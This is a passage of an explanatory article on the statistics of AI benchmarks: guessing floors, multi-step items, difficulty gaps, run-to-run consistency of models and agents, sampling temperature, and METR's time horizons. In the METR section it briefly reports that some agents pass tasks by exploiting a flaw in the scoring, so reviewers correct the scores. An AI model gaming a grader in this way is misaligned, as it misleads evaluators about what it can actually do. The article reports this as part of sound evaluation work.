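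When the success rate p equals the guessing rate g, the rate of improvement is zero. A model that guesses on all 100 items has the same score, within-item variance and pass@20 as model B, but its score starts to rise only when its ability approaches the items' difficulty. Partial guessing also slows improvement. At a success rate of 10 per cent, the rate of improvement is 0.09a per unit of ability if the model never guesses, but only 0.047a if half of those successes come from guessing.

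If a much weaker model also scores about 5 per cent on the same items, that score is probably a floor that any model reaches. The floor is usually much lower on tests with free answers, but it may not be zero, because a model can sometimes reach a correct number through faulty reasoning.

### Items made of many steps

Many difficult items require a chain of steps, and a single error can spoil the result. If an item has N steps, the model completes each with probability q, and the errors are independent, then

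p = q^N.

If a task has ten steps and each succeeds 74 per cent of the time, the overall success rate p is 5 per cent. If each succeeds 90 per cent of the time, p is 35 per cent. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) writes the same law using the chance of failure per step, ε, and proves that the success rate over N steps, (1 − ε)^N, is at most e^(−εN). For a fixed ε, the success rate falls exponentially with the number of steps.

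A multi-step item can improve much faster than a single-step item with the same success rate. Suppose an item has ten independent steps, and the chance of completing each one follows a logistic curve in ability with a slope of 1. At 74 per cent per step, the whole item succeeds about 5 per cent of the time. Raising each step to 90 per cent takes a gain of 1.15 units of ability and lifts the item to 35 per cent, while the same gain would lift a single-step item from 5 to only 14 per cent. The multi-step item's success rate rises by N × p(1 − q) per unit, where N is the number of steps, p is the item's success rate and q is the success rate of each step. At the starting point this is 12.8 percentage points per unit, against 4.7 for the single-step item, so the ten-step item initially behaves as though it had a slope of about 2.7. Gains of one, two and three units would raise its success rate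 from 5 to 30, 63 and 84 per cent.

Chains can also hide a model's progress completely. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes a 50-step item only 0.5 per cent of the time, while a model at 99 per cent per step completes it 61 per cent of the time. In a hundred attempts, the first model would probably succeed once or not at all, and most evaluators would consider the item out of reach.

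Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested this account by using reinforcement learning to train small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on problems with only one operation, then testing them on problems with two to five. The problems used four invented systems of rules, including a simplified Enigma machine and a set of knitting instructions, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Before training, the models had failed some of the longer problems in all 128 attempts, though their true success rate on these could still have been as high as about 2.3 per cent. After training, they solved 22.6 per cent of these problems at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of 60 per cent on the ones that met that threshold.

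Wang and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a five-step problem. A model that gets each step right 30 per cent of the time solves the problem 0.24 per cent of the time, and would fail 128 attempts in a row in about 73 per cent of cases. If it gets each step right 70 per cent of the time, it solves the problem 17 per cent of the time. In the experiment, accuracy fell roughly exponentially with the number of operations, and the product of the step success rates correlated with the final success rate at 0.69 to 0.96. The correlation shows that the two rise together, not that they are equal, and the training may have taught the models the notation as well as making each step more reliable.

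The evidence from more natural tasks is mixed. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) reports that the scores of 19 models on a Korean reasoning test stayed near zero until training computation reached about 2 × 10^25 operations, then rose suddenly. A regression fitted to the smaller models correctly predicted the larger models' accuracy on every step except the last. In one part of the test, that last step was simple division, so the paper suggests that errors had built up over the earlier steps. If so, the smaller models' accuracy on each step would have been an earlier sign of the jump than their final answers were.

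If chains of independent steps explained most difficulty, items with more steps should generally be harder. Kordi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between the number of reasoning steps and estimated difficulty in GSM8K, but −0.08 in the competition mathematics set. Written solutions may not break a problem into the same steps as a model does. Even so, counting steps would not help predict which competition items are close to being solved.

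The fast growth also requires all the steps to improve together. If only one of ten steps improves from 74 to 90 per cent, the success rate on the whole item rises from 4.9 to 6.0 per cent. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026) describes this problem in a household robot that had to rearrange a fridge, a task with about fifteen steps. More than half of the attempts failed at the first step, and almost none got past the fourth. A new way of grasping objects did better in repeated comparisons on new test cases, but the robot then went five rounds without completing a task.

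Even if every step improves, the one that improves most slowly eventually limits progress on the whole item. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) proves a version of this for models of increasing size. If the success rate on each step follows a simple scaling law, the success rate on the whole chain grows more slowly than such a law predicts, because the slowest-improving step accounts for a growing share of the remaining failures. An item with a 5 per cent success rate may have ten fairly reliable steps, or nine certain steps and one that succeeds one time in twenty. The second kind of item improves like a single-step item.

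The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) finds that agents' reliability falls faster with task length than independent errors would predict, and attributes this to positive correlation between errors. But correlation alone would slow the decline. If each step keeps its success rate of 74 per cent but failures tend to cluster in the same attempts, more attempts have no failures. In the extreme case, where an attempt either succeeds at every step or fails at every step, the whole item has a success rate of 74 per cent. A faster decline suggests that later steps are less reliable than earlier ones, perhaps because an early mistake makes later mistakes more likely. An agent that can notice and repair its mistakes would do better than the formula predicts.

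### Gaps in the difficulty of real benchmarks

How quickly scores rise therefore depends partly on how a benchmark's items are spread in difficulty. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) estimated that spread for 25 well-known benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, science, logic, medicine, instruction-following and tasks for AI agents.

For 21 of the benchmarks, Sun and colleagues ran 12 models, with 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters, between 4 and 32 times on each item. For the four agent benchmarks, they used published results from 15 to 66 stronger models, with one attempt per item. They fitted a Rasch model to each benchmark, with a guessing rate for multiple-choice questions, and rescaled the difficulties so that the easiest item in each benchmark was at 0 and the hardest at 1. Leaving out any one of the 12 models changed the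 estimates little.

The result for the per-attempt pattern depends on the assumption that items within a benchmark have equal slopes. Equal slopes scored better than separate ones on 21 of the 25 benchmarks, under a statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters. On the other four, the fits with separate slopes gave unreliable estimates. This supports equal slopes as a working approximation but does not show that the slopes are equal, because 12 models provide little evidence about the slope of any one item. The comparison also covers only items within the same benchmark, so two benchmarks could still have very different slopes.

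To measure how uneven a benchmark is, Sun and colleagues calculated how far its items would have to move, on average, to be evenly spread between 0 and 1. The distance was at least 0.1 on ten of the 25 benchmarks. It was largest for ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, at 0.178, and it was 0.164 for MATH-500, a widely used mathematics test. Sun and colleagues prove that an even spread is the safest reference when nobody knows where along the scale two models differ, though they do not claim it is always best. Any other spread could give too little weight to the region where the models differ.

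If item difficulties are unevenly spread, the score can rise faster or slower even when the model's ability grows at a steady pace. The score rises quickly when the model's ability reaches a difficulty level that many items share, and more slowly where there are few items.

Sun and colleagues' theorem on gaps concerns a benchmark's largest gap, the widest stretch of the difficulty scale that contains no items. It applies when a model improves by at least some fixed amount at every difficulty within an interval. If the interval is no wider than the largest gap, it may lie entirely inside the gap. In that worst case, no statistical test based on the benchmark can detect the improvement more often than it would raise a false alarm, however many times the evaluator runs each item. If the interval is wider, it must contain at least one item, and with enough attempts a test will almost certainly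 detect the improvement.

If an improvement lies entirely inside the gap, the success rate on every benchmark item is the same before and after. The results then have the same probabilities, so no analysis of them can distinguish the improved model from the original. Extra attempts reduce the uncertainty about existing items but give no information about difficulties that the benchmark lacks.

On eight of the 25 benchmarks, the largest gap covered at least a tenth of the scale. The widest was 0.217, in AMC23, a set of 40 problems from an American mathematics competition. The largest gaps in AIME24 and AIME25, which each contain 30 harder competition problems, were 0.179 and 0.158. In both, the five largest gaps together covered about half the scale. Developers often use these two tests to monitor reinforcement learning, so they could see a score that had barely moved and abandon a training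 run that was making progress.

Benchmark size does not explain all the wide gaps, although small benchmarks are bound to have some. HumanEval, a coding test with 164 items, had a gap of 0.165. For the typical benchmark, the largest gap was nearly four times as wide as expected if its items were drawn at random from an even spread. The widths are uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.017 to 0.041, so the two smallest of the eight, 0.113 and 0.119, may really be below 0.1.

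In the Rasch model that Sun and colleagues fitted, a gain in ability raises the chance of success on every item, so a gap in difficulty slows the rise in score but never stops it. At a slope of 1, an AI model in the middle of a gap 5.9 units wide solves the nearest items on either side 95 per cent and 5 per cent of the time. The chance of success on any item then rises by at most 0.0475 per unit of ability, less than a fifth of the rate for an item in the middle of the gap. The theorem therefore describes a more severe case than the Rasch model predicts, and it applies in full only if real gains are confined to a range of difficulty.

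Some evidence suggests that gains from training are partly confined to items of similar difficulty. Kordi and colleagues sorted the items of each dataset into ten groups by difficulty, trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. The gains were largest in neighbouring groups and faded with distance. Models sometimes did worse on distant groups than before training. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) raises a related objection to a single ability scale, since models can differ systematically in which items favour them, and adds a term for the match between each model and each item. If a newer model improves mainly on the kinds of item its predecessor already solves occasionally, its score will rise by less than a single ability scale predicts.

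Sun and colleagues also tried to fill the gaps. Their method, BenchFill, uses a language model to rewrite existing items until the results of the 12 test models place a new version near the middle of a gap. Human experts then check the item. Adding three items to each of eight benchmarks reduced the combined width of the three largest gaps by 21 to 39 per cent.

The method works only for items that some of the test models can solve. In a Rasch model, if every AI model makes the same number of attempts on each item, an item's estimated difficulty depends only on its total number of successes. Items that no model has solved therefore all get practically the same estimate, at the top of the scale, and its value depends on what the statistician assumed about difficulty before seeing the results. Some of those items may be just beyond the best model's ability and others 10 units beyond it. On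 a new benchmark where the best model solves only 5 per cent of the items, most may be items that no model has solved.

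## Coding problems run five times by 16 models

Of the models that researchers have run repeatedly on the same items, those that Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested on coding problems come closest to the per-item pattern. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, the researchers gave 16 language models from five providers the 100 newest free problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. Each model wrote a Python program for each problem, and a program counted as a success only if LeetCode's judge accepted it after running it against hidden tests.

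The researchers ran each model five times on each problem with each of two prompts, one detailed and one minimal. They dropped one problem because OpenAI's GPT-4.1 returned no answers to it under the detailed prompt. That left 99 problems and 16 × 2 × 99 × 5 = 15,840 runs. The figures below are for the detailed prompt, and the medians exclude two models that did not run under consistent settings.

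Zhou and colleagues estimate the within-item variance from each problem's observed success rate. If a model solves a problem in two of five runs, the observed rate is 0.4, and 0.4 × 0.6 is 0.24. As with the two-run method in the first section, that figure is too low on average, so they multiply it by 5/4 and get 0.30. For GPT-4.1, the estimates averaged 0.0545 over the 99 problems.

The between-item variance also needs a correction. GPT-4.1's observed success rates had a variance of 0.199 across problems, but some of that is chance, because five runs only estimate each problem's success rate. On average, chance adds one fifth of the within-item variance of 0.0545, or 0.011. Subtracting that leaves 0.188, so the intraclass correlation is 0.188 ÷ (0.188 + 0.0545), or 0.78.

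The median intraclass correlation was 0.744 under the detailed prompt and 0.77 under the minimal one. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7 per cent of the problems. A model with a 60 per cent chance of solving each problem would get the same result in all five runs on only about 9 per cent of them. The 79.7 per cent somewhat overstates how consistent the models are, since a model that solves a problem 90 per cent of the time still has a 59 per cent chance of passing all five runs.

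Models with almost the same score could differ in how consistently they solved each problem. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 54.1 per cent with an intraclass correlation of 0.65, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 53.3 per cent with a correlation of 0.83. A second attempt at each problem would add 8.7 percentage points to Gemini's score and 4.2 to Claude's. If the problems have equal slopes, Gemini's score would initially rise about twice as fast as Claude's for each unit of ability gained.

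Alibaba's Qwen-Turbo had the highest intraclass correlation, at 0.95. It solved 32 problems in all five runs, five in some runs and 62 in none. After one failure, its chance of success on a second attempt was 1.7 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest score at 86.7 per cent, solved most of the 62 problems that Qwen-Turbo never solved. It must have passed at least 244 of its 310 runs on them, even if it passed every run on the other 37 problems.

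Qwen-Turbo's own runs showed almost no sign of this, as the theory predicts when slopes are steep. The two models come from different companies, so the comparison does not predict how much Qwen-Turbo's successor will improve. Zhou and colleagues also could not rule out that a provider had returned a stored answer to repeated requests. That would push the intraclass correlation towards 1, and only Qwen-Turbo's comes close to 1.

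The lowest score among the 16 models was 30.9 per cent, so the LeetCode results do not test how consistently a model scoring 5 per cent would solve the same items. If the median intraclass correlation also held at 5 per cent, a model that had solved an item once would have a 76 per cent chance of solving it again.

### What more runs add to precision

The intraclass correlation also limits how much repeated runs can improve the precision of a score. Since extra runs shrink only the within-item variance, the most they can achieve, compared with a single run, is to divide the variance of the score by

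1 + within-item variance ÷ between-item variance,

which equals 1 divided by the intraclass correlation. Zhou and colleagues call this the variance ceiling. Its median was 1.34, with a range from 1.05 for Qwen-Turbo to 1.71 for Gemini 3 Flash.

For the median model, unlimited runs on the 99 problems would give a score as precise as a single run on about 133 problems. The confidence interval would be 14 per cent narrower than with a single run on the 99 problems, and five runs already narrow it by about 11 per cent. For Gemini 3 Flash, unlimited runs would narrow it by 23 per cent.

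Treating all 495 runs of a model as independent gives the wrong interval, whether an evaluator might want to predict the score on new problems of the same kind or only to know the model's average on these 99 problems. For GPT-4.1, that method gives a 95 per cent interval 8.6 percentage points wide. The interval should be 18.2 points wide for new problems and 4.1 points wide for these 99. Using the intervals for new problems, Zhou and colleagues could not separate 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs of models in their ranking.

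Evaluators therefore gain more precision from new problems than from new runs, unless problems are expensive to write and check. The researchers estimate that five runs per problem would be the best use of a budget only if a new problem cost roughly 70 to 90 times as much as one answer. The better reason to repeat runs is to measure whether a model solves a few problems reliably or all of them occasionally, which a single run cannot show. When Zhou and colleagues estimated the intraclass correlation from two runs on half of the problems, it differed from the value on the other half by about 0.1 on average. With five runs the difference was still 0.08, because the two halves contain different problems.

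### Sampling temperature

These results depend on a setting called temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. The software raises the probability of each possible next piece of text to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities don't change. A temperature of 0 amounts to greedy decoding.

Zhou and colleagues set the temperature to 0.3 for most models. This turns a 60 to 40 per cent choice between two tokens into 79 to 21, and a 90 to 10 choice into more than 99.9 to 0.1. They note that 0.3 is below the range of 0.6 to 1.0 common in studies of pass@k, and that the within-item variance would approach zero as the temperature did. They did not run the models at any other temperature, so the intraclass correlation at the usual settings is unknown, though it would probably be lower.

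In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured how the success rate on individual questions changes with temperature. They tested four open models with up to about 20 billion parameters on coding, mathematics and reasoning about other people's beliefs, typically drawing 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. At a temperature of exactly 0, with outside sources of randomness removed, every question has a success rate of 0 or 1, so a low overall rate means the model solves a few questions reliably and never solves the rest.

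As the temperature rose above 0, the success rate on nearly all the questions changed in one of two ways. On some questions it started at 1 and fell towards 0. On others it started at 0, climbed to a peak and then fell. Many of the second kind peaked at a temperature just above 0, and these were usually easy questions on which the model's single most probable answer happened to be wrong. A small rise in temperature therefore made a model sometimes fail questions it had always solved, and often solve some it had always failed. Both changes moved the model away from the per-item pattern, in which it solves each question either every time or never.

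The aggregate score may not reveal such changes. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, drew 1,024 answers per question at each temperature from 0.1 to 1.2. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, had nearly the same average success rate across temperatures on five tests, but the hard questions it solved at least once varied with temperature.

Some of those differences may be due to luck. In one of their examples, the model solved a competition problem twice in 1,024 attempts at a temperature of 0.7 and never at 0.9. If its true success rate was two in 1,024 at both temperatures, it would have a 14 per cent chance of failing all 1,024 attempts at 0.9.

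Setting the temperature to 0 does not make a model's output fully repeatable in practice, especially when the model works as an agent. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing reported problems in existing programs. Scores varied from run to run at least as much at a temperature of 0 as at the settings the models' developers recommend. Rounding errors in the servers' arithmetic can change a close choice between two words, and everything the agent does afterwards builds on that choice. On one task, two runs of the same model matched for the first 93 pieces of text, then differed slightly in wording, and one run failed while the other succeeded.

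The gain from retries can be large. Devstral-2, a coding model from Mistral, solved 35.4 per cent of the tasks per attempt at a temperature of 0 with one version of the agent software. Its pass@5, the share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts, was 24.9 points higher, at about 60 per cent. With other software and a temperature of 0.2, it solved 63.5 per cent per attempt, and it either passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 73 per cent of the tasks. Another model, DeepSWE-preview, did so on about 63 per cent at a temperature of 1.0. Both shares are below the 79.7 per cent that Zhou and colleagues found on LeetCode.

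### 83 tasks that a small agent never solved

The result depends on the mix of problems as well as the temperature. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of their result to a shortage of problems that the models solve about half the time, and they expect luck to matter more on a test with more of them. LeetCode labels 55 of the original 100 problems as medium, so its labels don't reveal the shortage. As with the human measures of difficulty in the previous section, a problem of medium difficulty for people may not be medium for a model.

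A November 2026 test of small coding agents also found few items with middling success rates, though the average score was much lower. Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, built an agent on Gemma 4 E4B, a small model from Google, and ran it on 128 tasks that each required fixing a reported problem in a public Python project. The baseline agent ran eight times on every task and passed 19.5 per cent of its runs. It solved ten tasks every time, 35 in some runs and 83 never. Nguyen estimates that variation within tasks makes up 34 per cent of the total variance, which implies an intraclass correlation of about 0.66.

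Two modified versions of the agent then ran four times each on the same tasks, one with a different way of editing files and the other with an extra sub-agent. On the 83 tasks that the baseline had never solved, the two versions succeeded in 10 of 664 runs and solved seven tasks at least once. Nguyen does not interpret this as evidence that the changes made new tasks solvable. The baseline could have missed those tasks by chance, since an agent that solves a task one time in ten has a 43 per cent chance of failing it eight times in a row.

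The ten successes also suggest that the 83 tasks differ in difficulty. If every task had the same small chance of success, the ten successes would probably have fallen on nine or ten different tasks. They fell on seven, and the chance of seven or fewer would be below 1 per cent. More likely, a few of the tasks have a success rate of around one in ten and most of the others have a much lower one. None of the 16 runs solved any of the other 76 tasks, but 16 failures on a single task rule out only success rates above about 17 per cent.

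A larger model solved some tasks that the small one never did. Nguyen ran agents based on the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 on 26 tasks from a separate set. The small agent had solved five of these at least once in six runs per task. The larger model solved the same five and six more, in fewer runs. The comparison is rough because the two models ran on different machines and the larger one ran in several versions.

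### Banking tasks with results in between

Agents' results on a given task are not always highly consistent from run to run. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) analysed the results of 22 models that had each tried 108 office and software tasks three times. The models failed all three runs in 65.0 per cent of model-task pairs, passed all three in 12.5 per cent and had mixed results in 22.5 per cent. These counts imply an intraclass correlation of about 0.58. The figure for a single model would typically be lower, because differences between models account for some of the variation in the pooled results.

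*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) found much more variation from run to run. The benchmark has 50 tasks in two simulated banks, such as working out a loan payoff and then making the payment with the right approval. Four leading models of autumn 2026 tried each task eight times. The number of tasks solved in some runs but not all was 41 for Grok 4.7, 37 for Gemini 4 Argon, 27 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 21 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

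The table compares these models on the 25 tasks that involve a conversation with a simulated bank employee. It also includes Qwen-Turbo on LeetCode and the small Gemma agent. The share of items with mixed results grows with the number of attempts, so the intraclass correlation is a fairer way to compare them. For the banking tasks, it can be calculated from the reported pass rate and pass^2.

| Model and test | Attempts per item | Score | Never solved | Sometimes solved | Always solved | Intraclass correlation |
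|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Turbo, LeetCode | 5 | 34.7% | 62 | 5 | 32 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 4 E4B agent, Python projects | 8 | 19.5% | 83 | 35 | 10 | 0.66 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, banking | 8 | 42.5% | 11 | 9 | 5 | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, banking | 8 | 44.0% | 7 | 16 | 2 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, banking | 8 | 36.5% | 6 | 18 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7, banking | 8 | 36.5% | 3 | 22 | 0 | 0.12 |

Each banking figure is uncertain because it rests on only 25 tasks. The language model that plays the employee may also cause some of the run-to-run variation. But the other 25 tasks have no such conversation, and their intraclass correlations were still only 0.22 for Grok, 0.41 for Gemini, 0.56 for Sol and 0.62 for Opus, all below the LeetCode median.

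Rupawalla's grading probably contributes. An attempt passes only if it meets every scored requirement, which makes the tasks resemble the multi-step items in the previous section. In one task, the agent had to credit a customer for two returned purchases and charge the processing fees once. The models charged the fees twice in 27 of 32 attempts. Opus still passed in two of its eight attempts and Sol in one.

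Two models in the table, Sol and Grok, resemble A and B from the first section. On a single attempt at the conversational tasks, Sol scored 42.5 per cent and Grok 36.5 per cent. Over eight attempts, Sol solved five of the 25 tasks every time, and Grok solved none that consistently. But Grok solved 22 of the tasks at least once, while Sol solved only 14.

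## METR's time horizon: half of the two-hour tasks, or each of them half the time

METR's best-known measure is a length of time, whereas the coding and banking tests produce a percentage of items solved. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon might always solve half of the two-hour tasks and never solve the others, or it might solve every two-hour task on half of its attempts. METR's results for OpenAI's GPT-5 lie between these cases, but closer to always solving the same half.

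### Timing people and fitting a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest is a multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person about three seconds. One of the longer tasks involves making a program that tests trading strategies run about 30 times faster, which takes eight hours.

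The researchers hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and timed them on the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person took an hour and another took four, the length is two hours. For 21 tasks without usable human times, the researchers estimated the length.

AI agents then attempt the same tasks. An agent is a model combined with software that lets it run commands and edit files. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times per task. METR's web page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, specifies six independent runs. A program scores each run as a pass or a fail. Some agents pass by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, so reviewers check suspicious runs and correct the scores.

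METR next fits a logistic curve to each agent's results:

chance of success = σ(β × log₂(h ÷ t)),

where t is the length of the task, h is the agent's time horizon and β is the slope. This is the two-parameter curve from item response theory, with the logarithm of the human time as the difficulty and the logarithm of the horizon as the ability. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* gives an average slope of roughly 0.6, which means that the odds of success fall by a factor of 1.8 each time the task length doubles. An agent with a two-hour horizon would then succeed 50 per cent of the time on two-hour tasks, 35 per cent on four-hour tasks and 23 per cent on eight-hour tasks.

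The human times are also uncertain. On the longer tasks, 286 of the 558 human attempts succeeded, and METR leaves the failures out of the average. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting them raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more robust than any single horizon.

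### GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to METR's results page, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

At a slope of 0.6, the curve gives GPT-5 a 59 per cent chance of success on a 90-minute task and a 44 per cent chance on a three-hour one. If every task of a given length had the chance on the curve, six runs on the same task would all succeed or all fail only 3 to 5 per cent of the time. GPT-5's runs did so on about two thirds of the tasks.

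Suppose GPT-5 has an even chance on every task where its results were mixed and is perfectly consistent on the others. Its average success rate is then 50 per cent, which gives a total variance of 0.25. Only the mixed third of tasks contributes to the within-item variance, which is one third of 0.25, or 0.083. The intraclass correlation is 1 − 0.083 ÷ 0.25, or about 0.67. If GPT-5 has solved a task once, it has an 83 per cent chance of solving it again.

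However, passing all six runs of a task doesn't show that a model would always solve it. A model with a 90 per cent chance of solving a task on each attempt passes all six runs 53 per cent of the time, and one with a 10 per cent chance fails all six just as often. GPT-5 could produce the same thirds, on average, without being certain to pass or fail any task. If it solved half of the tasks 93.5 per cent of the time and the other half 6.5 per cent of the time, six runs of each task would produce about a third with all passes, a third with all failures and a third with mixed results. The intraclass correlation would be 0.76.

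These two examples are near the possible extremes. Given METR's thirds, the average of p⁶ + (1 − p)⁶ over the tasks is two thirds, so the average of p(1 − p) must be between 0.061 and 0.086. With an overall success rate of 50 per cent, the intraclass correlation must then be between 0.66 and 0.76. If GPT-5 made eight runs per task, as the models in the 2025 paper did, the upper limit rises to 0.81. METR's thirds are round figures, so the true limits are somewhat wider.

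On tasks of about two hours, most of the variation in GPT-5's results came from differences between tasks. Luck still mattered, so retrying would help anyone able to check the answers. GPT-5 solved about half of the tasks in a single attempt and about two thirds at least once in six attempts.

### A steeper curve for each task

METR's curve shows how success changes with task length, and the curve for any one task must be steeper. At a slope of 0.6, the average success rate at the 50 per cent point rises by 0.6 × 0.25, or 15 percentage points, for each doubling of the horizon. If tasks of the same length have equal slopes, this rate equals the slope of each task's own curve multiplied by the within-item variance. Dividing 0.15 by 0.083 gives each task a slope of 1.8, three times that of METR's curve. With the smallest within-item variance that the thirds allow, the slope would be about 2.5.

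The difference matters for forecasts. If a model solves a task 5 per cent of the time, a slope of 1.8 means its success rate on that task rises to 24 per cent after the horizon doubles once and to 66 per cent after it doubles twice. If the model instead averages 5 per cent across a group of tasks of the same length, METR's curve gives an average of 9 per cent after one doubling and 15 per cent after two. The group's average rises more slowly because most of its tasks are still far beyond the model, while it already solves a few fairly often.

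This calculation assumes that later models find the same tasks hard. Kwa and colleagues found some support for this, an average correlation of about 0.73 between different models' success rates across the tasks. Part of that correlation must come from task length, because long tasks are harder for every model.

Models other than GPT-5 also give consistent results across repeated runs. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) analysed METR's public data on 26 models and 228 tasks. In 83 per cent of the sets of runs by one model on one task, either every run passed or every run failed. A curve based only on task length, assuming independent runs, predicts about 60 per cent. That prediction is already high because many of the tasks are much shorter or much longer than a given model's horizon, so nearly every attempt passes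 or nearly every attempt fails.

Nguyen and Fithian conclude that the assumption of independent runs is "certainly wrong", but that the curve of average success against task length may still be right. They define the horizon as the task length at which the average success rate across tasks is 50 per cent. This definition applies whether a model solves half of the tasks every time or all of them half the time.

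To allow for the unanimous sets, they fit a more elaborate item response model. Each task's difficulty depends on its length and its family of similar tasks, plus a random difference. Each AI model's success rate on a task then varies around the value implied by the model's ability and the task's difficulty. Repeated runs on one task therefore count as partly redundant evidence, and a model's results on many different tasks have more influence on the fit.

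### Ord's half-life

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler account of METR's data in May 2025. Ord assumed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, with the minutes measured in human working time. This is the law for items made of many steps, with each minute as a step. It gives

chance of success = 2^(−t ÷ h),

where t is again the length of the task and h is the 50 per cent time horizon. The horizon acts as a half-life, as in radioactive decay. An agent with a one-hour half-life succeeds on 50 per cent of one-hour tasks, 25 per cent of two-hour tasks and 12.5 per cent of three-hour tasks. Taken literally, the formula gives every task of a given length the same chance.

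Ord's formula has one parameter for each agent, while METR's has two. Both give a falling S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of task length, and both curves pass through 50 per cent at the horizon. Ord drew the one-parameter curve over METR's charts of success rates for groups of tasks of similar length. It fitted better than METR's curve for some models and worse for others, and Ord judged the two about equal overall. A formal statistical comparison had not yet been done.

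Ord also checked the formula against METR's estimates. Since 0.8 cubed is about 0.51, by the formula an agent should succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks about a third as long as its 50 per cent horizon. METR had estimated a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 15 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered this close enough to a third, given the noise in the estimates.

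Each point on METR's charts is an average over many tasks, so the fit does not show that individual tasks behave this way. An agent with a half-life of two hours averages 25 per cent on four-hour tasks, whether it solves every task a quarter of the time or solves the same quarter of the tasks every time. Any falling curve, including Ord's, can describe the share of tasks at each length that an agent always solves.

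Repeated runs distinguish the two cases. If every four-hour task had a 25 per cent success rate, six runs of the same task would all succeed or all fail only 18 per cent of the time. On tasks near its half-life, GPT-5's runs all succeeded or all failed about two thirds of the time, so the literal version of the formula does not hold for it.

Ord allowed for a weaker version of his argument, in which some tasks are riskier per minute than others. The average success rate over such tasks no longer follows the formula. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and four hours on the other half. Its average success rate falls to 50 per cent at a task length of 1 hour 52 minutes, but does not fall to 25 per cent until tasks are 2 hours 40 minutes longer. The risky tasks account for most of the failures at short lengths, so the successes at longer lengths come mostly from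 the safer tasks.

Gus Hamilton later found this kind of slowdown in METR's data. Hamilton used a formula from the statistics of survival times,

chance of success = 2^(−(t ÷ h)^K),

which is Ord's formula when K is 1. A value of K below 1 means that the chance of failure per minute declines with the length of the task. The estimates were below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and about 0.4 for humans. Ord accepted that the hazard is probably not constant. A declining hazard could mean that agents make fewer fatal mistakes later in a task, or just that tasks differ in risk, and average success rates cannot show which.

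### What two parameters leave out

In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, a lead researcher on its 2025 paper, warned against reading too much into the fitted logistic curve. The curve has only two parameters, so it cannot match the success rates on very short and very long tasks separately. A new model that does better on long tasks can therefore have a lower estimated 80 per cent horizon, even if it does no worse on short ones.

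Suppose a model has a horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.6, which gives it an 80 per cent horizon of 24 minutes. Its successor does better on tasks of several hours, which raises the fitted horizon to 150 minutes and flattens the slope to 0.5. The 80 per cent horizon then falls to 22 minutes, though the successor may handle 24-minute tasks as well as the old model did.

The choice of formula also matters a lot when the success rate is not near 50%. The table shows what three formulas give for a model with GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes.

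| Success rate | Ord's constant hazard | Declining hazard, K = 0.6 | METR's logistic curve, slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2 minutes | 7 seconds | 41 seconds |
| 80% | 44 minutes | 21 minutes | 28 minutes |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 20% | 5 hours | 9 hours | 11 hours |
| 5% | 10 hours | 26 hours | 68 hours |

METR estimated GPT-5's 80 per cent horizon at 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, well below the 44 minutes expected under a constant hazard. But METR reads the 80 per cent horizon off its fitted logistic curve, so the figure partly depends on the choice of that curve.

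The three formulas differ most at the ends. Depending on the formula, the task length at which this model would succeed 5 per cent of the time ranges from 10 to 68 hours, and the longest tasks in METR's 2025 set took about 30 hours. A 5 per cent time horizon therefore depends mostly on the formula.

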